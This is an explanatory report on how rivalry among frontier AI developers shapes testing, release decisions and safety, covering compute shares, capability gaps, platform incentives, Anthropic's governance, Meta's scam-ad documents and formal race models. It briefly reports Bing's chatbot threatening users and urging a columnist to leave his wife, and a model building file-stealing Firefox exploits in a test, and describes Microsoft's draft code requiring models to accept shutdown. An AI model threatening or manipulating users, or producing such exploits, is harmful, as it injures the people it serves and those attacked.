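# How competition among a few AI companies affects the way they weigh risk

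## The firms at the frontier and the ways they compete

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 there are about a dozen such companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) rank highest on general tests of capability. They compete for the same customers and share some suppliers. Each must decide how much testing is enough before it releases a new model to the public, and a mistake can hurt people who never dealt with the firm. This report covers how rivalry among these firms changes their decisions about testing and release, and how it changes what they want from the law.

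### The developers and their suppliers

Five American companies lead in computing power. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and Meta Superintelligence Labs are both part of platform companies, large firms whose main business connects many users, sellers or advertisers. The fifth is Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Musk founded it in March 2023, according to Quartz. It bought the social network X two years later, and the rocket company SpaceX has since bought it.

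The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), Z.ai (the maker of GLM) and MiniMax. They compete largely through open-weight models. A developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models but keep the weights private. Some American firms also publish weights, as Amazon did with its model Ergo on December 1, 2026.

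AI developers depend on chipmakers and cloud companies. Nvidia is the best-known supplier of AI chips. Google designs its own, which Broadcom produces, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei make others. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and other providers, some of which also own shares in the AI companies they rent to. SpaceX rents spare capacity to Anthropic and Google, its direct competitors.

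Epoch AI expresses each developer's computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount. Its estimates for the end of 2025 are these:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
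| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how either company divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

Ownership of AI hardware is more concentrated than its use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of the computing power shipped since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

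### How far apart the firms are

The gaps between the leading firms are small. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place with 169 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Argon matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, a model about six weeks older, which suggests Google was roughly six weeks behind Anthropic at the time. On November 9, Anthropic moved ahead with 174. Less than three weeks later, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI level with it again.

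These differences are smaller in users' preferences than in benchmark scores. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another. By the usual formula for such ratings, a voter would prefer the highest-rated of the four to the lowest about 53% of the time. DeepSeek was 79 points below the leader, so a voter would prefer the leader to DeepSeek about 61% of the time.

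Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mantell and Stewart estimate six to seven months for cybersecurity, though that estimate relies on few tests for some models. All of these comparisons use released models, so the true gap is larger if the leading laboratories have stronger private models, which Raschka acknowledges is possible.

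The followers are much further behind commercially. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI alone serves around one billion people. Whether the field looks like a tight contest or a near-monopoly therefore depends on whether one measures the three-month lag in capability or the tenfold gap in revenue.

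### Why so few firms can take part

The main barrier is fixed cost, which a firm must pay before it serves any customers and which does not shrink if few customers come. Computing power for training leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 cost about $35 billion. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research and development. A smaller company would have to match much of that research spending with far less revenue.

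The large platform companies can cover such costs with money from their other businesses, though the spending has begun to strain them. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, and that all except Microsoft spent more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in. The four largest spenders invested 84% more in that quarter than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

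A company with enough money to buy AI chips may still be unable to get them. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, Epoch AI notes, so a newcomer has to wait behind them or rent from them. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But much of the rest belongs to cloud companies that build their own AI models.

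Talent and data also matter, although they are harder to count. Few researchers have run very large training projects, and new firms tend to hire them from older ones; several of the eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk had worked at Google DeepMind. Meta's position suggests that hardware cannot replace such people or their methods. It had more computing power than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, yet it was not in the top group that Stanford HAI listed three months later. A firm with many users can also learn from what they accept, correct or abandon. Closed developers see how customers use their models, while publishers of open-weight models often do not. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training on such feedback as a possible advantage for closed developers.

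These barriers are highest for a firm that wants to lead. A follower can study published methods, train on the answers of stronger models and wait for costs to fall. This probably helps explain how Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier with a small share of the world's chips. Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models and describes the open-weight field as far more crowded.

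### Competition on price and quality, and the race to be first

Much of the rivalry is ordinary competition to offer a better or cheaper model. In July 2026, SpaceXAI marketed a coding model as less expensive than its competitors' products. Mozilla, which favours open models, cites one in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its price. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. In this kind of competition, a firm that launches a month late loses roughly a month of sales, plus any customers who settle on a competitor's product in the meantime.

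A race is competition in which arriving before rivals brings a reward beyond that of a good product. The reward might be customers who find it hard to switch, or a model that speeds up its developer's own research so much that its lead keeps growing. With such a reward at stake, a month's delay can cost a firm far more than a month's revenue. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

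The same article describes an episode that looks like a race but is better understood as ordinary competition for a customer. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Nobody had to arrive first for this to happen; it was enough that a second supplier was available. (Anthropic gained something too, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days.)

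The record so far gives only modest support to the idea that the frontier is a race in the strict sense. By Globaia's count from Epoch AI's data, the top score has passed from one laboratory to another 12 times since March 2023, or about once every four months. No firm has yet turned an early arrival into a lasting lead in capability. Those who expect a race can answer that the decisive advantage will come once AI does most of the work of AI research. Bogaart and colleagues mention that possibility in discussing Anthropic's unusually large jump in November 2026, but call the score "just one data point". Belief in a race may affect a firm's conduct as much as a real race would, because executives who think there is a prize for being first will act accordingly, an effect that formal models of races describe precisely.

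### The safety externality

Even a firm with no rivals has a reason to take more risk than the public would like. When its model causes harm, part of the loss, called the safety externality, falls on other people, and the firm doesn't count that part when it weighs the risk.

Suppose a firm would gain $50 million by releasing a model now, but there is a 1% chance that the model will cause an accident with $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million. If the firm would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $10 million, so it expects a net gain of $40 million and releases the model. If it had to pay for all of it, it would expect a net loss of $50 million and hold the model back.

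In general, the firm releases when *B* > *s* × *p* × *L*, where *B* is the gain from release, *s* is the share of the damage that the firm bears, *p* is the probability of an accident and *L* is the damage. With the numbers above, the firm would accept any probability of an accident below 5%. If it bore the full loss, that threshold would fall to 0.5%.

The externality also distorts testing. If further tests and repairs cost $15 million and removed nine-tenths of the risk, a firm that bears a tenth of the loss would save only $9 million in expected damage, so it would skip them. A firm that bears the whole loss would save $90 million, so it would pay for them and then release the model, with an expected gain of $25 million.

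The example, like the firm's calculation, leaves out the benefit users get beyond the price they pay. Including that benefit would favor earlier release. The example also treats the share *s* as fixed. Courts can raise that share by making firms pay damages, and customers can raise it by leaving after an accident. The share falls when bankruptcy limits a firm's losses to what it owns, or when a harm is hard to trace to a particular model.

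Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at Epoch AI gave Z.ai's open-weight model GLM 5.3 the security fixes for the Firefox browser before those fixes had reached users. Working offline and without human help, the model built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. If criminals had done the same, the losses would have fallen on some of Firefox's 200 million users, and probably very little on Z.ai.

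### The steps of a release decision

A release decision is a firm's choice of when to make a model available, to whom, and with what safeguards. Pressure from rivals and the externality both affect this choice at several points.

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, code and images, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Much of the expense comes before this training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only a minority for final training runs. So by the time a model is ready for testing, the firm has spent most of the money and earned nothing from the model.

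Staff then test the model internally. Some tests measure how useful it is, and others check for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or to help someone make a biological weapon. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the firm tests for and what it does when it finds them. The time allowed for testing matters a great deal, because testers can miss an ability that they would have found with another few weeks.

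Outside testers, including private evaluators and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, may then examine the model. They can catch problems that the firm's own staff missed or did not want to find. But they often work under voluntary agreements, which let the developer decide how early they start and how much they can see.

The results should determine the safeguards. A developer can train the model to refuse more requests, add filters that screen questions and answers, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and protect the weights against theft. Each of these has drawbacks. A strict filter also blocks legitimate customers, such as a security engineer trying to repair a real fault, who may get help from a competitor's model instead.

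Finally, the firm chooses who gets access, and in what order. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public thirteen days later. A limited release lets a developer observe real use while few people can do damage. Afterwards, the developer can still tighten a closed model's filters or withdraw it, but it can do neither once it has published a model's weights, because other people then hold copies and can remove the safeguards.

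## What large platform companies gain and risk by releasing AI

OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from AI models, while a platform company has another business to protect. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in about $162 billion from search advertising in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. A chatbot that answers questions directly could replace some of the searches that bring in that money. Whether such a company releases AI faster or slower than a specialist laboratory depends largely on what it expects rivals to do while it waits.

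### Replacement and preemption

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow found that a monopolist that no rival can threaten gains less from an invention than a firm in a competitive market, because part of what the monopolist earns from the invention only replaces profit it already had. Economists call this the replacement effect. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite result in 1982 by assuming that a newcomer could compete for the same invention. An established firm that does nothing may then lose its existing profit, so it will outspend the newcomer to get the invention first, which is called the preemption effect.

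Suppose a search company and a newcomer could each launch a chatbot, with these yearly profits:

| Who launches | Search company's profit | Newcomer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| Search company | 120 | 0 |
| Newcomer | 40 | 50 |

If the search company faces no newcomer, the chatbot raises its profit from 100 to 120, a gain of 20. The newcomer would gain 50. If the chatbot costs 30 to develop, the newcomer would build it and a search company with no rival would not, as Arrow's argument predicts. But once the newcomer is developing a chatbot, the search company earns 120 if it launches first and 40 if the newcomer does, so launching first is worth 80 to the search company and 50 to the newcomer.

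The established firm has more to gain than its rival from being first whenever a single seller would earn more than the two firms combined (here 120 against 90). This is usually the case because competition pushes prices down.

Neither result carries over neatly to AI. Arrow considered a cheaper way of making an existing product. For new products, *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive if the new product is better than the old one. Gilbert and Newbery assumed that one firm wins a patent and keeps the other out. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that if the winner can sell the patent, the more efficient developer always wins the race. No patent covers chatbots in general, so Google could not have shut OpenAI out by launching first, and preemption matters in AI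 only to the extent that early users stay.

Uncertainty about a rival can still make an established firm hurry. Hsu and Lambrecht's *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information* models an incumbent that does not know how much its challenger must spend, and finds that even a small chance of losing the race leads the incumbent to invest too early. Google was in a similar position in 2022 because it had no access to OpenAI's internal information.

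### Users, reputation, liability and data centres

A platform company can offer a new model to people who already use its products. Google shows AI answers in its search results and sells advertisements beside them, Microsoft has added models to its office software, and Amazon has a chatbot in its shopping app. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) give these examples in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). A laboratory without such products has to find its own users or pay someone else to reach them.

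The same reach makes mistakes more damaging. A search engine that gives false answers may lose users and advertisers who never asked for a chatbot. A new laboratory faces less of this risk because it has fewer customers.

A platform also has more to lose in court than a start-up. A start-up with $1 billion in assets can pay at most a tenth of a $10 billion loss, whereas Alphabet could pay all of it. If courts hold developers liable, the threat of damages therefore restrains a rich firm more. Anthropic, now worth over $1 trillion, is no longer such a start-up. It warned investors that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover the largest accidents, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

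Money already spent on data centres gives companies a reason to launch products that will use the hardware. If a company writes off $10 billion of chips over five years, they cost it about $167 million a month whether or not anyone uses them. Meta planned up to $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, and Google announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The pressure to launch is weaker for a company that can rent the hardware out. One cloud company told the FTC that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner laboratory ran out of money.

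Suppose the search company has built the chatbot, and releasing it now would bring expected losses of 25 from lawsuits and lost reputation. Six months of testing would remove those losses, but the newcomer might launch in the meantime, with probability *q*. If we ignore the profit lost during the delay, releasing now is worth 120 − 25 = 95, and waiting is worth 120 − 80*q*. The company should wait if *q* is below about 31%.

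The newcomer has less to lose from an early release. If it would lose only 5, it should wait only when the chance of losing its prize of 50 by waiting is below 10%. So the platform can be more willing to wait, even though it has more to gain from being first, but only until a rival looks likely to launch soon.

### Google and Microsoft in 2022 and 2023

Google's behaviour around the launch of ChatGPT fits this pattern. In May 2021 it presented LaMDA, a model that could hold open-ended conversations, but did not offer it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In December, Google's leaders told staff that wrong answers posed a greater "reputational risk" to Google than to a start-up, CNBC reported. The New York Times then reported that managers had declared a "code red", and in January 2023 it reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept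 when releasing AI.

Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023. Promotional material showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have been reacting to the error, Microsoft's progress, or both. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain six weeks after the announcement, calling it an experiment.

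Google probably had reasons for its earlier caution besides concern about harm. A chatbot's answer cost more to produce than a page of search results, and Google had no proven way to sell advertisements beside it. These were also costs of replacing search with a chatbot, and they would have held Google back even if LaMDA had never made a mistake.

Microsoft is a large platform company, but in search it was in the position of a newcomer, because its search engine, Bing, had only a few percent of the market. Microsoft told investors that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. On February 7, 2023, it began a limited preview of a Bing chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. Within ten days, users had published conversations in which the chatbot insulted and threatened them, and it had urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife.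 Microsoft responded by limiting users to five questions per conversation and fifty per day. The episode did Microsoft little lasting harm, but Bing gained less than one percentage point of the market that year.

### Platforms as owners of laboratories

Microsoft could move quickly because it had a partner. Three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic by January 2025, when FTC staff published their study of the partnerships. The commission had ordered the five companies to supply information a year earlier, and the staff drew on internal documents from the companies. In the table below, the middle columns give the amounts from the staff report, and the last column gives later holdings.

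| Partnership | Invested by January 2025 | Laboratory's promised cloud spending | Later stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | About 27% (October 2025) |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | 14.7% (November 2026) |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | 13.7% (November 2026) |

The laboratories paid much of the investment back to the investors for computing, which the FTC staff called "circular spending". Some agreements also gave the cloud company a share of the laboratory's revenue, a right to be consulted, or access to its technology and finances. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that Microsoft could continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared.

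In at least one partnership, the laboratory could not launch a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. A laboratory under such a term has to coordinate its release date with a company that may also sell competing models. The staff did not claim that any of this was illegal. They relied on documents supplied by September 2024, so individual terms may have changed since then.

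The partnerships have since loosened in some respects and grown in others. A contract no longer bars Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) on its own, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received its stake of about 27%, then worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

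Amazon's $18 billion investment in Anthropic was worth $159 billion at the price of Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing, according to *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (Liverance, 2026). Amazon also has a $110 billion cloud contract with Anthropic. It could raise its stake to 23.8% by converting the rest of its loans into shares, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026). Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and four other suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock, which gives Microsoft an interest in both leading specialist laboratories.

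Owning part of a rival should give a platform somewhat less incentive to beat it. If the search company in the example owned 14% of the newcomer, it would receive 7 of the newcomer's profit of 50. Being first would then be worth 73 to it instead of 80, and it would wait to finish its tests as long as the chance of being beaten was below 34%, up from 31%. Selling computing power to the newcomer would further reduce the loss from being beaten. But a platform also profits when the laboratory it partly owns releases sooner and sells more, while the public will probably blame the laboratory first if something goes wrong.

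### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic's listing closed on November 20, 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), about $93.5 billion in total. Shareholders who think a company is too cautious can usually vote out its directors, sue them or sell their shares. Anthropic has given its shareholders little voting power and made lawsuits harder, but it cannot stop them from selling.

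Two small groups hold most of the voting power at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Amazon and Google hold stock that generally has no votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

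These arrangements have limits. If most of the founders cannot agree, their special share follows the votes of the public shareholders. The share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left for 90 days. A board committee can also reject the trust's choice for one of the trust's directors and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch report.

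Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. This status helps protect the board from lawsuits if it gives up profit for safety, but does not require it to do so in any particular case.

Anthropic can still face financial pressure in other ways. It is spending billions of dollars more than it earns, so it may need investors again, and a low share price would make raising money more expensive. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. That condition may affect a release decision more than any shareholder vote, since delaying a model could cause Anthropic to miss a revenue target. The founders also have a personal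 financial interest. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and would keep about $4 billion after giving away the 80% they have pledged.

### Harm and revenue at Meta

Protection from shareholders does not by itself make a company careful. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and internal documents show in unusual detail how the company's managers weighed harm against revenue. Reuters reported on the documents in 2025, and the articles appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

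Most of the documents concern fraudulent advertising. In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that about 10% of the year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. They put revenue from the most clearly suspicious scam advertisements at about $7 billion a year and expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to one document, revenue from the legally riskiest scam advertisements, $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement". In the release formula, Meta's gain was larger than the part of the damage it expected to pay.

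Meta also limited the cost of enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million. Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices. But managers planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and other prohibited advertisements from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027.

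Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta did not give Reuters a corrected revenue estimate, so outsiders cannot tell how far off the first one was.

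Taiwan's experience suggests that the size of the penalty mattered. In 2024 its regulators told large platforms to check the identity of every advertiser, and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit there, and Meta verified its advertisers ahead of the deadline. Taiwan's government says that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% after it tightened its rules. But Meta found in its own tests that its systems redirected many of the blocked advertisements to users in other countries. Staff estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. In November 2024 Meta was considering doing so voluntarily, but it dropped the plan in 2025 and continued to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

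Reuters also obtained Meta's rules for its AI chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved. The rules permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Stone said that this passage was an error that contradicted company policy, and Meta removed it after Reuters asked about it. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta had disregarded the warning he gave two years earlier about chatbots and minors.

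Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for launching digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the companions boring. Meta did not comment on that account. If the account is accurate, it shows how a platform's existing business can shape its AI. Meta earns more when people spend longer on its services, so a boring chatbot costs it money even if nobody switches to a rival.

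### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft, by contrast, has said publicly that it would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said in November 2025 that accelerating "at all costs" would be "a crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). A month later he promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us" (Bloomberg, 2025, *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*).

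In September 2026 Microsoft turned these promises into a draft code of conduct for its own models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. These rules would sometimes make a model less useful than a competitor's, so a company that cared only about beating rivals on capability would have little reason to write them.

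Microsoft, however, may be giving up less than a specialist laboratory would. It can sell OpenAI's models where its own fall short, and many of its business customers want software they can reliably stop. The draft did not govern the training of any model when Microsoft published it, but the company intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

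## The view that rivalry makes every firm take more risk

Each firm deciding whether to finish its tests has to guess how soon the other will launch. In the chatbot example, the search company would wait if the chance of being beaten was below 31%, and the newcomer only if it was below 10%. If each firm puts the chance at 20%, the newcomer decides to launch at once. The search company would have waited, but it launches too when it sees the newcomer getting ready, so both chatbots reach the public without the tests.

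Some people think rivalry makes every frontier AI developer take more risk. They think executives' good intentions don't matter much, because a careful firm that falls behind leaves a less careful one to decide how much risk to take. Much of their argument relies on mathematical models, since no race to build very powerful AI has finished yet.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

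A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and interprets enmity in commercial terms. Firms mind losing less if the advantage of being first is weak, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy they depend on.

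In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*se*/μ. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain equals this expected loss of ε/*n* when *s* = μ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team wants to change its safety as long as the others keep theirs. The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

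More teams raise the danger because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose missing precautions matter. Each team therefore has less to lose by cutting safety, while a given cut improves its chances of winning by as much as before.

The other two cases give the teams more information. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas in the paper produce these probabilities of disaster:

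| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous in this model because teams can use it to see when they need to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it finds that it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team would have to accept a safety level Δ below the leader's to overtake it. Overtaking is worth that risk unless the leader has already lowered its own safety to Δ/*e*, where *e* measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A leader with a narrow lead therefore gives up nearly all its precautions.

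This last case looks most like the frontier of 2026, where the leading firms are weeks apart and benchmark scores are public. But taken literally, the formula implies that OpenAI and Anthropic, which tied for first place in October 2026, would have taken no precautions, when both tested and restricted their models. The model is therefore better at showing whether a change makes firms more or less careful than at predicting how careful they will be.

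The teams also make themselves worse off. In the table's example, five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, each have an expected payoff of 0.08. If all five chose complete safety, each would still win a fifth of the time and have an expected payoff of 0.20. No team can reach that outcome alone, because the first to add precautions would mainly make the others more likely to win.

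Some of these results reverse under other conditions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Information about rivals can also reduce risk-taking. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and find that when states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities also keeps a state from cutting safety in the mistaken belief that it is behind. That mistake may matter among people too, since participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised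 AI Race Experiment* (2026) often chose the unsafe option even when its risk to them was highest.

A more basic objection is that a team in this model loses only what it hoped to win if there is a disaster. With *e* = 1, a disaster is no worse for the team than losing the race. Several heads of frontier developers have said that AI could kill everyone. An executive who believes this would fear a disaster more than losing the race, and would probably slow down.

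### Racing when success has a negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to make firms cautious. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

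They also identify a critical number of firms. When more firms than this compete, they cut safety so far that the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, yet they keep racing. With fewer firms, one that reaches AGI can expect to gain.

A small example shows how that can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rivals, has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it, and a catastrophe costs every firm 300. The firm that wins expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. A firm that stays out while a rival wins expects −0.3 × 300 = −90. If nobody built AGI, every firm would get 0 and be better off, but a single firm cannot stop the others by leaving the race. In an account of the paper published by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda says a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they took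 part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

A firm without rivals would face a choice between −20 for building AGI and 0 for not building it, so it would wait until AGI was safer. This argument is the sharpest form of the claim that rivalry itself creates risk. It could also explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, even if their warnings are sincere.

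The critical number also matters for policy. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on danger depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical number. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because a firm can do more safety work without falling behind, so a limit on chips could do harm. Above it, extra resources add to the danger. Whether today's industry is below or above it depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much firms value being first, and estimates of both vary enormously.

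*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) extends this argument with a model of two players deciding when to deploy AGI. In the example above, the firm gains 70 by winning instead of losing. If the loss from a catastrophe were 3,000 instead of 300, the firm would expect −830 from winning and −900 from losing, and the difference would still be 70. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether the firm wins or loses, so it cancels out. In Tan's model, the "suicide region" is the set of conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss, and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan expects that smaller AI disasters would not stop the race, because they would leave the winner's prize in place.

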